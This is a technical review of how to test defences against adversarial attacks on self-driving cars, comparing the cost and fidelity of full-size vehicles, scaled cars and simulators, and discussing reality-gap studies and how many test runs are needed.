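The article is Quartz's *What it really costs to turn a car into a self-driving vehicle*. It is almost ten years old. Low (2017) reposted an extract on 8 March 2017 in *What Does It Really Cost To Make A Self-Driving Car?* The prices come from Oliver Cameron, who ran the self-driving car team at Udacity, a training company that had built such a car for one of its courses.

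Cameron estimated that the equipment cost about $250,000, bringing the total to around $300,000 with a $50,000 Volvo. Shen and colleagues quote the article correctly, but their figure excludes the car. The $20,000 figure given by Demontis and colleagues does not appear in the article. They may have dropped a zero, since "more than $200,000" would be consistent with Cameron's estimate.

Quartz lists prices for only some of the equipment. The large lidar on the roof cost about $85,000 and four smaller ones $32,000. Radar cost $10,000, cameras $6,000, computer hardware $5,000, and a motion sensor for places without satellite reception $4,000. These items total $142,000, which leaves about $108,000 of the estimate unexplained. Cosmin Laslau, an analyst at Lux Research, thought such high estimates reflected one-off engineering costs more than hardware. Even if he is right, a laboratory that builds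 a single car has to pay for the engineering too.

Lidar made up $117,000 of the itemised $142,000. Five lidars at $1,000 each, the low end for American-made units today, would bring the total down to about $30,000. This estimate is rough because the other prices have also changed, and a cheap lidar may not cover the full 360 degrees, as the roof unit did.

### What a vehicle costs now

Research cars are still expensive, even though lidar has become cheaper. *B-ROVERette*, a University of Michigan listing for a one-tenth-scale model car, puts the cost of a full-scale test vehicle at more than $200,000. The university has a reason to quote a high price because it is promoting a cheaper alternative, but its figure is close to Cameron's.

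Much of the money goes on making the car controllable by software. A drive-by-wire car accepts electronic steering, throttle and brake commands from outside software, which an ordinary car may not. Shen and colleagues have a Lincoln MKZ converted to drive-by-wire, with an emergency stop switch and an industrial computer. It carries one lidar, five cameras, two long-range radars and precise positioning equipment. Their other vehicle is a car-sized chassis with similar sensors.

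An ordinary car running Openpilot, the open driver-assistance software, costs far less. Openpilot needs a compatible car model and a small add-on computer, so "more than $20,000" is a reasonable estimate for this kind of test vehicle. Such a car could test a defence for lane keeping, but not a check that needs lidar. Roberts (2025) also points out in a Tallinn doctoral thesis, *Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software*, that Openpilot is a Level 2 system, which makes it unsuitable for studies of full autonomy.

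Scaled-down cars are even cheaper. A DonkeyCar, a small radio-controlled car with a camera and a hobby computer, costs a few hundred dollars. An F1TENTH car, a one-tenth-scale racer that usually carries a lidar, costs a few thousand. Designs such as *AV4EV*, an open-source electric vehicle that can drive itself or be driven by a person, directly or remotely, fall between these and full-size cars.

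### The rest of the bill

A laboratory with a car still needs somewhere to drive it. For one experiment, Shen and colleagues got a permit from their university's transportation department to reserve a dead-end, single-lane road. Such a road is enough for driving up to a stop sign, but not for a test at highway speed or with other traffic. A permanent facility costs more. According to Florida Polytechnic University's *Autonomous car arrives at Florida Poly to enhance research at new facility* (2021), a $350,000 grant paid for only part of the simulation facility that houses the university's drive-by-wire Ford.

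Someone also has to sit in the car, ready to brake, and someone else usually has to run the attack and watch the data. The attack equipment can be simple or expensive. Shen and colleagues tested an altered stop sign by printing the pattern and laying it over a portable sign, but lidar spoofing needs custom hardware.

Damage is a bigger problem in security research than in most vehicle testing, because many attacks are supposed to cause a crash. A simulated car can hit an altered traffic cone 100 times without being damaged. Roberts tested lidar spoofing on a real shuttle as it overtook another car. The other car was moving in the simulation, but it was parked in the real test because a safety assessment ruled out a moving car near pedestrians and other vehicles. Safety rules can therefore make a real-vehicle test less realistic in one respect than the simulation it is meant to confirm.

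Simulation avoids the cost of a test track and repairs, but it still requires engineering work. Shen and colleagues note that researchers have to modify a driving simulator before it can represent an attack, for example by changing how it draws a road surface or what it sends to a sensor.

### Test beds from recordings to full-size cars

Several kinds of test bed fall between a folder of images and a $200,000 car, and they differ in which parts of the test are real. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving. It divides a test into six parts, each of which can be real or simulated: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensor data, the estimate of the car's position, the vehicle's motion, and the computer with its driving software.

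The cheapest test replays recorded sensor data. In a software-in-the-loop test, the driving software runs on an ordinary computer and controls a simulated car. A hardware-in-the-loop test adds physical equipment, such as the vehicle's own computer, but still gives it simulated inputs. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real vehicle responds to surroundings that are partly or wholly virtual. Mixed-reality testing overlaps with vehicle-in-the-loop testing. For example, a real car might drive on a real, empty road while software inserts virtual pedestrians into its sensor data.

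The table lists the usual arrangement for each, roughly in order of cost.

| Test bed | Road and traffic | Sensor data | Driving computer | Vehicle motion | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Real, but fixed | Real, recorded | Usually a desktop | Fixed by the recording | Computing and data |
| Software in the loop | Simulated | Simulated | Desktop | Simulated | Graphics card, engineering time |
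| Hardware in the loop | Simulated | Usually simulated | Real | Simulated | Vehicle hardware and its connections |
| Scaled car | Real, in miniature | Real | Real, but small | Real, in miniature | Hundreds to thousands of dollars, plus a small track |
| Vehicle in the loop | Partly or wholly virtual | Often simulated | Real | Real | Drive-by-wire car, test stand or empty track |
| Mixed reality | Real road, some virtual traffic | Real, with virtual objects added | Real | Real | The same car and track, plus software to insert objects |
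| Full-size car | Real | Real | Real | Real | Over $200,000 for the car, plus track and crew |

All of these except recorded data can run in a closed loop. The order is not strict, since a simple scaled car may cost less than the computer in a hardware-in-the-loop test. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that the names alone do not show which parts are real, so a paper should list the parts instead of relying on a label. Even "real" can be ambiguous, because a study may use the word for recordings.

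The best test setup depends on what the defence does. For a defence against stickers on signs, the printed sign and the camera should be real, because ink, glare and lens blur affect the result. A scaled car can provide both. For a slow consistency check, the computer matters most, and hardware in the loop may be enough. If the defence responds to an alarm by braking hard, the tester needs real brakes and tyres, but the pedestrian in front can be virtual.

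Mixed reality can make tests of consistency checks misleading. If the software adds a pedestrian to the camera image but not to the lidar data, a check that compares the two will report an attack. The alarm is correct in a sense, but it doesn't show how the check would treat a real pedestrian. The tester has to add each virtual object to the data from every sensor the defence uses, with matching position and timing.

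Lambertenghi and colleagues found 56 studies that combined simulation with real equipment to narrow the reality gap. Of these, 28 used a vehicle in the loop on the road and 21 used mixed reality, but only 6 connected a real vehicle controller to a simulation. Roberts also found few hardware-in-the-loop test beds for self-driving. One he describes, RAMN, connects vehicle control units to driving software but lacks lidar and the kind of powerful computer that a self-driving car needs.

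### Real vehicles compared with simulation

Shen and colleagues compared real vehicles with simulation on six criteria. Real vehicles were better on one, fidelity, because the car, the sensors and the surroundings all take part in the test. Simulation was better on the other five:

- affordability
- safety
- flexibility, meaning how easily a tester can change the scenario
- efficiency, meaning how quickly a tester can repeat and revise a test
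- reproducibility, meaning whether another group can run the same test

Among the papers they surveyed with system-level tests, eight used simulation and three used real vehicles.

Low fidelity can make a simulator's five advantages worthless. If a simulator draws a sticker incorrectly, a thousand cheap and repeatable runs will produce the same wrong result. Shen and colleagues think the loss of fidelity is tolerable, partly because simulators are improving and partly because their measurements for one attack agreed fairly well with the physical world. They also argue that a simulator is just another environment, and that a practical attack or defence should cope with a change of environment.

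Simulator tests are better at revealing possible faults in a defence than at showing that it will work on the road. A failure gives the designers a reason to investigate, although the simulator may be at fault, but a success shows only that the defence coped with one environment, which differs from the road.

### Borrowing a car or a track

A research group can use vehicles and test sites that it does not own. Holloway (2019) reported in *AutonomouStuff, Center for Autonomy partner in use of autonomous vehicle Polaris GEM* that a supplier had lent the University of Illinois an electric research vehicle as part of a long-term partnership. The University of Minnesota's *State-of-the-art vehicle to drive CAV research* describes a Chrysler minivan with three lidars and four cameras that the university intended as an adaptable test bed for many kinds of project. Roberts lists three real-world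 sites that support security testing: Mcity in Michigan, the ZalaZone track in Hungary and a laboratory at Tallinn University of Technology.

About 90% of the experiments in the literature Roberts reviewed took place in simulation. He attributes the shortage of real-world tests to limited facilities and safety constraints, though he sees recent growth in such tests. A group that gets access to a track still needs a car that runs its software and a crew that knows the car.

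Remote access would help groups that lack even a suitable computer. More than 100 teams took part in a hacking contest that used an early version of PASS, the shared simulation platform from Shen and colleagues. Two of the five winning teams suggested offering the platform online because it needed so much computing power. Shen and colleagues planned such a service, but their project website offers the code only to selected groups on request. According to Roberts, PASS and three other security test platforms have not been developed further since their release. A shared platform needs years of maintenance, and a research grant may not pay for that.

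### Attacks on two small cars

The best recent example of low-cost hardware testing is *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, March 2026), which used two small vehicles. The JetRacer steers its front wheels like an ordinary car and runs on an Nvidia Jetson Nano, a small computer for machine learning. The Yahboom X3 has a more powerful Jetson Orin NX and wheels that let it move sideways. The main measurements come from the Yahboom.

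Each vehicle followed a track using one camera. A neural network processed the lower half of the image and output a point on the road to steer towards. Each run had 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds under attack. The normal phase gave each run its own baseline, which reduced the influence of factors such as a weak battery. Nguyen and colleagues ran each attack ten times, along with ten runs with no attack. They also ran sham attacks, which went through the same procedure without changing anything.

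The table shows averages for four of the attacks. Steering deviation is the difference between the steering value during the attack and its average in normal driving.

| Attack | Steering deviation | Change in processing time per frame | Fall in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | n/a | n/a |
| False steering commands | 0.723 | +2.1% | 0.3% |
| False lane lines from a projector | 0.274 | −6.5% | none |
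| Repeated small changes to the camera image | 0.419 | +3,360% | 68.5% |
| Dropped camera frames | 0.083 | +25.3% | 74.8% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that each type of attack leaves a recognisable "fingerprint". For instance, false commands turn the wheels without slowing the computer, while dropped frames slow the system but hardly affect the steering. A defence might use these patterns to decide how to respond.

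One of the fingerprints, the huge rise in processing time, probably depends on the experiment. It occurred because the vehicle's own computer ran the camera-image attack, which took ten rounds of calculation for each altered frame. An attacker who prepared a sticker in advance would not add this load, so a defence that relies on high processor load to detect attacks would miss it.

Some of the averages are also uncertain. The steering deviation for false commands has a 95% confidence interval from 0.226 to 1.220, and the results table does not mark it as statistically significant. For an attack that delayed frames, the same table marks the change in processing time as highly significant even though its confidence interval includes zero, so the interval or the significance mark must be wrong.

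Nguyen and colleagues give four reasons for not testing any defences. A defence would have changed the system and blurred the fingerprints. A fixed system without defences was easier to reproduce and made the comparison between attacks fairer. They wanted to describe the attacks first and leave defences to later work. The heavier defences also needed more computing power than the vehicles had.

The computing limit matters most to anyone testing a defence on such a car. At 30 frames a second, the software has 33 ms for each frame. In a few log entries from normal driving, processing took 17 to 22 ms, which leaves 11 to 16 ms for a defence. A defence that ran the network on ten noisy copies of each image, one after another, could easily need over 100 ms. It might still be fast enough for a real car, whose computer is much faster but also has much more to do. A scaled car can therefore show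 that a defence is light enough for a small computer, but not that it is too heavy for a real car.

### What scaled cars cannot show

A scaled car has a real camera, real lighting and real delays, and it drives in a closed loop. Braking is another matter. A one-tenth-scale car at 1.5 metres per second covers its miniature road as quickly as a full-size car at 15 metres per second, or about 34 mph. The distance a car needs to stop is

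d = v² / (2a)

where v is its speed and a its deceleration. If both cars brake at 7 metres per second squared, the full-size car needs 16 metres. The small one needs 16 cm, which corresponds to only 1.6 metres at full scale. A defence that recovers a hidden stop sign very late could therefore succeed on the small car and fail on the large one.

Raising the speed does not solve this. Nguyen and colleagues found that above 3 metres per second, control became unstable even without an attack, and the effects of attacks were harder to distinguish. The JetRacer was also 18% more susceptible to false steering commands than their other vehicle, so a result from one small car may not carry over to another, let alone to a full-size one.

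Small cars often lack the parts of the driving stack that make the biggest difference in system-level tests. The vehicles in this study had no lidar, sensor fusion or object tracker. In the stop-sign simulation by Shen and colleagues, the tracker was the main reason attacks with high component-level scores failed. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure collisions, lane departures or the vehicle's true path, and they acknowledge that steering deviation is only a proxy for safety.

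Few researchers have checked how far results from small cars apply to full-size ones. Of the 235 studies Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only one set out to test whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size car.

### How many runs are enough

The price of each run also limits how much a test can prove. Suppose a car with a defence fails in a share p of runs under attack. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that n clean runs leave plausible at 95% confidence:

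p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten runs without a failure exclude only failure rates above about 26%, so a defence that fails one time in five could still pass. Thirty clean runs lower that limit to about 9.5%, and getting it below 1% takes 299. At ten minutes a run, including resetting the car and the attack, 299 runs take about 50 hours on the track. If the track and crew cost $500 an hour, a figure chosen only for illustration, testing one attack at one speed costs $25,000. A single failure raises the requirement to 473 runs, or about 79 hours.

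Simulation makes many more tests practical. Roberts made five runs on the real shuttle, but simulated 300 overtaking manoeuvres in 8.3 hours on one desktop computer, at about 100 seconds each.

Small tests can still show that a defence makes a large difference. If an attack succeeds in all ten runs without the defence and in none of the ten with it, the defence almost certainly helps. If the defence were useless, the chance that all ten successful attacks would fall in the undefended runs would be about 1 in 185,000. But ten runs cannot show that the defended car is safe. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres of driving to show a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers.

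The formula also assumes that the runs represent the conditions of interest. If a team drives past the same sign 299 times on one sunny afternoon, the 1% limit applies only to that sign in that light. In a simulator that behaves identically every time, 299 repeats of one scenario amount to one run. Roberts varied the other car's speed and starting distance to make 50 different scenarios and ran each six times. Even with varied scenarios, the limit applies to failures in the simulator, and the rate on a real road may be higher or lower.

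## Building a simulated test and checking it against reality

Failure rates differ between a simulator and a road because the simulator replaces the sensors, the car and the traffic with models, and every model has errors. These errors can enter at several points in each simulation step.

### One step of a closed-loop simulation

Suppose a simulated car is approaching a stop sign at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second. The simulator keeps a record of everything in the scene, including the car's position and speed. It uses this record to draw the image the car's camera would take and, if the car has a lidar, to calculate where each laser pulse would land. The driving stack processes this data as it would real sensor data and returns steering, throttle and brake commands. A vehicle model calculates how the car responds. The simulator then advances the scene by a fraction of a second and draws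 the next image from the car's new position.

In symbols, each step consists of

oₜ = S(xₜ), aₜ = D(oₜ), xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, aₜ)

where xₜ is the state of the scene at step t, S the sensor model, oₜ the sensor data, D the driving stack with its memory of earlier frames, aₜ its commands, and F the model of how the car and the traffic move. Of the three functions, only D would also run on a real car.

At 20 steps a second, the car covers 0.67 metres per step. The planner in PASS, Shen and colleagues' shared test platform, brakes at 3.4 metres per second squared, so the car needs about 79 steps and 26 metres to stop. If the sensor model makes the sign slightly too easy to recognise, the car brakes early and every later image changes, so a small error at the start can have a large effect on the result.

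Some simulation set-ups stop the simulated clock while the driving stack calculates, so a defence that takes half a second per frame appears to add no delay. A fair test has to either keep the clock running or add the delay measured on the vehicle's own computer.

### Connecting an attack and a defence

In PASS, by Hu, Shen and colleagues, a program called the bridge carries sensor data from the simulated world to the driving stack and returns the stack's commands. A tester can add an attack in three places, and a defence in two of them.

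To simulate an attack that alters something on the road, the platform can load flat or solid objects anywhere in the scene. In one hacking contest, entrants designed a pattern for the side of a truck and tried to make the car crash into the truck. The simulator draws the pattern as part of the scene, so its appearance changes with distance and viewing angle.

Sensor spoofing takes place on the bridge, where a short piece of code can shift the satellite position or add points to a lidar scan before the data reaches the stack. Input cleaning and some consistency checks can run there too, but the order matters, because a cleaning step that runs before the attack code has nothing to clean and the defence will look useless.

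The remaining place is inside the driving stack, where an attacker with access to the software might replace a model with a backdoored one. A defender might replace the detector with one trained to resist attacks, or add a part that compares the outputs of two others. PASS makes these changes fairly easy because it offers a modular system with replaceable parts, as well as complete stacks such as Apollo and Autoware.

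Text files describe each driving scenario, including the road, the car's starting position and its sensors. Hu and colleagues provided 45 stop-sign scenarios and almost 1,000 traffic-light scenarios. The platform calculates component-level scores, such as the share of frames in which an attack succeeds, and system-level scores, such as collisions and trip delay. However, Shen and colleagues demonstrated it on stop-sign attacks, not on a defence.

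Researchers should report where in the simulation they added an attack. The simulated lighting and camera affect a sticker placed in the scene, but not one edited into the images on the bridge between the simulator and the driving system.

### Which simulators still have maintainers

PASS ran on SVL, a simulator made by the electronics company LG. LG suspended development on 1 January 2022, less than four months before Hu and colleagues presented PASS at a workshop. The code stayed public, but the last version needs an LG cloud service to download maps and vehicles and to start a simulation. LG said it would try to keep that service running until the end of June 2022.

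Users later reported that SVL's cloud service had stopped working. In *Cloud Service don't work*, a discussion on SVL's code page, one user had finished the simulations for a project, then cleared the local files and could not download them again. A volunteer project, *SORA SVL*, began building a local replacement for the cloud service. Anyone who wants to repeat a PASS experiment today has to get SVL working with a local replacement or move the experiment to another simulator, where the results may differ.

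CARLA, an open-source simulator common in attack research, is being developed on two versions of the Unreal game engine. Version 0.10.0 moved to Unreal Engine 5.5, which draws more realistic camera images (MattRoweEAIF, 2024, *CARLA 0.10.0 Release with Unreal Engine 5.5!*). The later version 0.9.16, which was still the newest release on CARLA's news page in April 2026, uses Unreal Engine 4.26 (MattRoweEAIF, 2025, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*). The same sticker may look different in the two engines, so "tested in CARLA" is an incomplete description without the version number.

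AWSIM is designed for the Autoware driving stack. The Autoware Foundation had worked with SVL until LG wound it down. The foundation then compared several simulators and chose AWSIM for a bus project. The Japanese company TIER IV transferred AWSIM to the foundation on 7 May 2026, according to the Autoware Foundation's *AWSIM* page. AWSIM uses the same message formats as the actual vehicle, which should make it easier to move a defence between the two.

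A newer approach reconstructs a scene from a recorded drive, so that software can draw it from positions where the camera never was. Radiance Fields' *CARLA Adds NuRec Support with V0.9.16* reports that CARLA 0.9.16 can replay such scenes using Nvidia's NuRec software. The street looks more realistic, but in a plain replay the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car being tested does.

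The same CARLA release works with Nvidia's Cosmos Transfer1, a generative model that changes the weather, lighting or buildings in simulated images according to a text prompt. This could help testers check whether a defence raises false alarms in unfamiliar surroundings. Using it in attack tests is riskier because the model may also change the sticker, so the tester would have to confirm that the sticker's pattern is still intact.

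*Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents another security platform, which combines attacks with natural disturbances such as severe weather and overexposed images. This combination suits the testing of defences, which have to distinguish one from the other. The paper's comparison with earlier platforms needs some caution because it marks PASS as having no planning and control, although Shen and colleagues describe both.

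### Drawing the attack correctly

Even a well-maintained simulator can misrepresent an attack. A common shortcut is to put a plain green patch on the object, render the scene, and then paste the attack pattern over the patch in each image. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) points out two faults. First, the software has to locate the corners of the patch again in every frame, and an error of a couple of pixels can make the pattern look very different from one frame to the next, which would not happen with a printed sticker. Second, the pasted pattern does not respond properly to the lighting in the scene.

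Phute and colleagues argue that the changes between frames make attacks look stronger than they are, and defences weaker. This may be true of many defences, but not all. A filter that flags regions that do not match their surroundings would detect a wrongly lit pattern more easily than a real sticker, and the flicker would help a check that compares successive frames. Such defences could do well in the simulator because of these faults and then miss the printed version.

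Phute and colleagues' software, ALLUDE, puts the attack pattern on the object's surface before Unreal Engine draws the scene. They sampled 100 of 5,400 possible combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and attack method. In 14 of these, the detector missed the object even without an attack. Counting only missed objects would have wrongly attributed those 14 misses to the attack.

The attack also succeeded much less often when the camera moved. Of the combinations that could be scored, it succeeded in 78% with a fixed, raised camera and 20% with a camera that flew over the object. A car's camera moves with the car, so testing a defence with a fixed camera may exaggerate the threat.

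Their results also suggest that every simulated test should include, as a control, a car with a random pattern not designed to mislead the detector. They measured how well a detector found each car on a scale from 0 to 1. An unaltered car scored 1.00 at noon, at dusk and at night. A car with a random pattern scored 1.00, 0.10 and 0.00, and one with CAMOU, a published attack pattern, scored 1.00, 0.00 and 0.00. At dusk and at night, the attack did hardly any better than random paint. A defence that restored detection in those conditions might only be correcting for unusual paintwork or for a weakness in the simulated lighting.

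An attack may also weaken when researchers move it into a simulator. When Cornelius and colleagues transferred a T-shirt pattern to a pedestrian in CARLA, it misled the detector from only a limited set of camera positions. A pattern they created in CARLA also worked from farther away. Stopping a transferred pattern is therefore an easier test for a defence than stopping one designed for the simulator.

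*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses photographs of a real place to reconstruct the scene as a large number of small, semi-transparent coloured blobs, a method called Gaussian splatting. It then attaches the attack pattern to the surface of an object in the reconstruction and draws it from new positions.

Unlike Phute and colleagues, they compared their images with photographs of printed patterns. They tested seven objects, including three road signs, using about 305 images per scene and an image classifier as the target. The table shows the share of images in which the attack succeeded at some of the distances and viewing angles. "Pasted pattern" means they adjusted a flat pattern to the viewing angle and laid it over the finished image.

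| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed pattern, photographed | AdvScene | Pasted pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

Pasting was very inaccurate at steep angles within 1 metre, where the printed pattern almost never worked. AdvScene was much closer, but its headline figure of 99.3% consistency with the photographs overstates its accuracy, because it compares only the overall success rates and so lets overestimates at some distances cancel out underestimates at others. Averaged over all eight groups of distance and angle, the error is 6.3 percentage points for AdvScene and 19.0 for pasting.

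The largest errors occurred beyond 3 metres, where almost all of a car's approach to a sign takes place. Yuan and Zhang acknowledge this and rely mainly on the shorter distances. Both tools also move the camera along preset paths, with no driving stack to respond to detections. They can improve the images in a closed-loop test but cannot replace the test.

### The reality gap and its two errors

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulation and in the matching real situation. It can affect the images, the car's motion, the timing or the behaviour of other road users. In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues describe two ways it can make a test misleading. If the simulator is easier on the car than reality, the car passes in simulation but fails on the road, which creates false confidence. If the simulator is harder, the car fails in simulation for reasons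 that would not arise on the road. They call this second error a false alarm, but "false failure" avoids confusion with a defence that reports an attack when there is none.

Both errors can affect the attack as well as the defence. If an attack works only on the road, a simulated test will make a defence seem unnecessary. A defence may also seem useful because it stops an attack that works only in the simulator and doesn't threaten real cars.

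Of the 235 studies in the review, 94% report measurement or validation, but only 61 (26%) report measures from more than one of four families: sensor data, the driving system's behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. A simulator can do well on one family and badly on another. Its images may closely resemble photographs even though the simulated car stops in a different place from the real one. Lambertenghi and colleagues add that even a study with several kinds of measure may not establish which difference changed the result.

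### Twenty real drives and one simulated drive

Shen and colleagues checked PASS against reality with one of their stop-sign attacks. They mounted a phone behind the windscreen and drove towards the altered sign at 10 mph from 300 feet (91 metres) away. They repeated the drive 20 times with the sign in different positions. They recorded one matching drive in the simulator, then ran the object detector on every frame and compared its confidence scores for the stop sign in the real and simulated drives.

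Shen and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when two series rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship. It averaged 0.75 over the 20 drives and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. They conclude that the simulator was accurate enough for their purpose, at least for this type of attack.

The result is encouraging, but correlation is a weak test of a simulator because it does not measure how close the simulated values are to the real ones. If the detector's confidence in the simulator were always half its confidence on the road, the correlation would still be 1. But if the stack accepts a sign at a confidence of 0.3, the simulated car would not accept it until the point where confidence on the road would be 0.6, when the car may be much closer to the sign.

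The sign also grows steadily larger in every drive, so some correlation would be likely even in a poor simulator. Shen and colleagues did not report the correlation between the altered sign in simulation and an ordinary sign on the road, which would have been a useful baseline. They found every correlation statistically significant, but each drive has about 400 frames, and neighbouring frames are so alike that they provide far fewer independent measurements.

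Another comparison partly fills the gap by including success rates. The same attack succeeded at 12 of 15 distances and angles in the simulator, compared with 11 of 15 in the original research. A second attack succeeded in 66.4% of frames in the simulator, compared with 63.5% in the original outdoor test.

All this evidence concerns what a detector finds in images of altered stop signs. The real drives did not test whether the driving stack would have stopped the car, and none of the comparisons included a defence, lidar spoofing or false satellite signals.

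### The same car in four kinds of test

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) made a more complete comparison in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. They used a DonkeyCar, the small radio-controlled car, with a camera and a depth sensor that served as a lidar, and built a matching simulation. They compared software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality tests with fully real ones. In the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car drove using only simulated sensor data. In the mixed-reality tests, it used real sensor data with virtual objects added.

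The tests covered two driving systems, an end-to-end system that steered from camera images and a modular system that found obstacles with the depth sensor. Obstacles stood on straight sections of the easy track, and on or just after a bend on the hard track. A third track was in a different room. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane.

| Driving system and track | Real | Software in the loop | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
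|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

Both errors appear in the software-in-the-loop column. On the hard track, the end-to-end system failed every simulated run but no real one, which is a false failure. In the new room, it passed every simulated run but failed every real one. The direction of the error therefore depended on the track as well as the simulator, so a tester could not correct for it with a fixed safety margin.

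The differences between simulated and real driving came mainly from sensor data. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the modular system the exact positions of the obstacles, its real-world failures on the hard track fell from four in eight to none. The average gap between its simulated and real paths also shrank, from 1.37 metres to 0.25. Simulated camera images of obstacles were much less like real ones than mixed-reality images were, scoring 0.21 compared with 0.93 on a common measure of image similarity where 1 means identical.

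The simulated motion had errors too. The real car turned left in a circle with a radius of 1.79 metres, but the simulated car's circle was 0.81 metres tighter. The error for right turns was only 0.16 metres, perhaps because the developers had tuned the simulation on right turns. Given the same throttle commands for three seconds, the simulated car reportedly travelled 30% farther than the real one at a 70% lower average speed, and these two figures are hard to reconcile.

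There were few runs. If the modular system's real and simulated failure rates on the hard track were equal, a split as uneven as four failures to none would still occur about 8% of the time. For the end-to-end system's split of five failures to none, the probability is 0.8%. Lambertenghi and colleagues also warn that their simulator was not fully photorealistic, which may have widened the gap. They expect similar problems, though of a different size, with industrial simulators and full-size vehicles.

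Mixed reality agreed best with the real runs, but its virtual obstacles still didn't line up exactly with the real ones. With two obstacles 40 cm away, the overlap between the virtual and real outlines in the camera image was 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. At 160 cm, the overlap was 0.29 and the lidar positions were off by 14 cm. A defence that compares camera and lidar data might report these misalignments as an attack.

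### When simulators disagree

The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues cites studies in which simulators gave results that differed from each other and from reality for the same driver-assistance system. It also cites work showing that repeated runs in one simulator can end differently. Timing is one possible cause, because the simulator and the driving stack often run as separate programs, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which frame the stack processes next.

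Random variation of this kind can make a useless defence look useful. Suppose a team runs 50 scenarios once without the defence and once with it, and the car has a 20% chance of failing on every run. On average, the car will fail without the defence and pass with it in eight scenarios (50 × 0.2 × 0.8), and do the reverse in another eight. If a paper described only the first group, the defence would appear to have prevented eight failures.

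The remedy is to repeat each scenario several times in both conditions and report how much the results vary. Shen and colleagues recorded only one simulated drive for their comparison because they considered the simulator's results generally stable. That may be true of detector confidence on a straight road, but a tester should confirm it by measuring the variation between runs.

Running the test in a second simulator also helps. If a defence works in CARLA and fails in AWSIM, at least one of the two results depends on the simulator. Agreement between the simulators is weaker evidence, since both may leave out the same thing, such as dirt on the camera lens.

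### Why false alarms may rise on real sensors

The reality gap especially affects defences that look for small inconsistencies. A driving stack has to handle noisy data anyway, and its tracker smooths out many errors, but a consistency check treats the same errors as possible signs of an attack.

Suppose a check compares camera and lidar measurements of the distance to an object ten times a second. In simulation, the two differ by random errors with a standard deviation of 20 cm, and the developers set the alarm at a difference of 80 cm. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the check raises a false alarm about once every 26 minutes. If the standard deviation on real sensors is 40 cm, the same check raises one every 2.2 seconds, about 700 times as often.

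Requiring three alarms in a row would bring the rate back down to about one every 18 minutes, but only if the errors are independent. Errors from a slightly misaligned camera are not, because the camera gives the same error frame after frame.

The figures are invented, and none of the reality-gap comparisons above tested a defence, but simulated and real sensor readings do differ. In the scaled-car study, simulated lidar points were about 11 cm from the real ones on average, and the largest errors averaged more than a metre. Developers can raise the threshold to suit real sensors, but the check will then miss smaller attacks, so a detection rate from the simulator no longer applies.

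Before arranging any matched drives, a team can do an inexpensive check by running the defence on several hours of data recorded by real sensors during ordinary driving and counting the alarms. This check cannot show how the car would react, but if alarms occur every few seconds, the defence is not ready for a closed-loop test.

### Checking with matched runs

A proper check uses the same road layout, speeds, sensors and attack in the simulator and in reality. It has to include runs in both settings for all four combinations of attack or no attack and defence or no defence.

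| Condition | What to compare between simulation and reality |
|---|---|
| No attack, defence off | Path, speed, stopping point, distance at which the car finds the sign |
| Attack, defence off | Missed detections at each distance and angle, traffic violations |
| No attack, defence on | False alarms per hour, added delay, unnecessary braking |
| Attack, defence on | Time until the defence responds, traffic violations |

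The team should add a control in which the sign carries a random pattern, since the ALLUDE results show that odd paintwork alone can defeat a detector. The team should tune the simulator on one set of real runs and judge it on another, because a simulator will match the runs used to adjust it. It should also decide beforehand how large a difference between simulated and real results it will accept.

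If the results do not match, the scaled-car study offers a way to find the cause. Sending the same recorded commands to both cars tests the vehicle model F, because this bypasses the driving stack. Comparing sensor data from the same positions tests the sensor model S. Giving the planner the exact positions of objects bypasses perception. If the two cars then behave alike, the mismatch probably comes from the sensor data or the software that interprets it.

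The most important number is the improvement that the defence brings, which is

Δ = (failure rate without the defence) − (failure rate with the defence)

under attack. Suppose the defence lowers failures from 60% to 10% in simulation but only from 40% to 30% on the road. The simulator's failure rate for the undefended car is wrong by 20 percentage points, which might seem tolerable. But Δ is 50 points in simulation and 10 in reality, so the simulator has exaggerated the benefit fivefold. A check that left out the defence could not have revealed this.

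Measuring Δ on a real car takes many runs. With ten runs in each condition, the 10-point improvement has a margin of error of about 42 points either way, and with 100 runs it is still about 13. A team that can do only a few runs will learn more by measuring quantities such as the stopping position, or the distance at which the car first registers the sign, because these give more information per run than a pass or fail.

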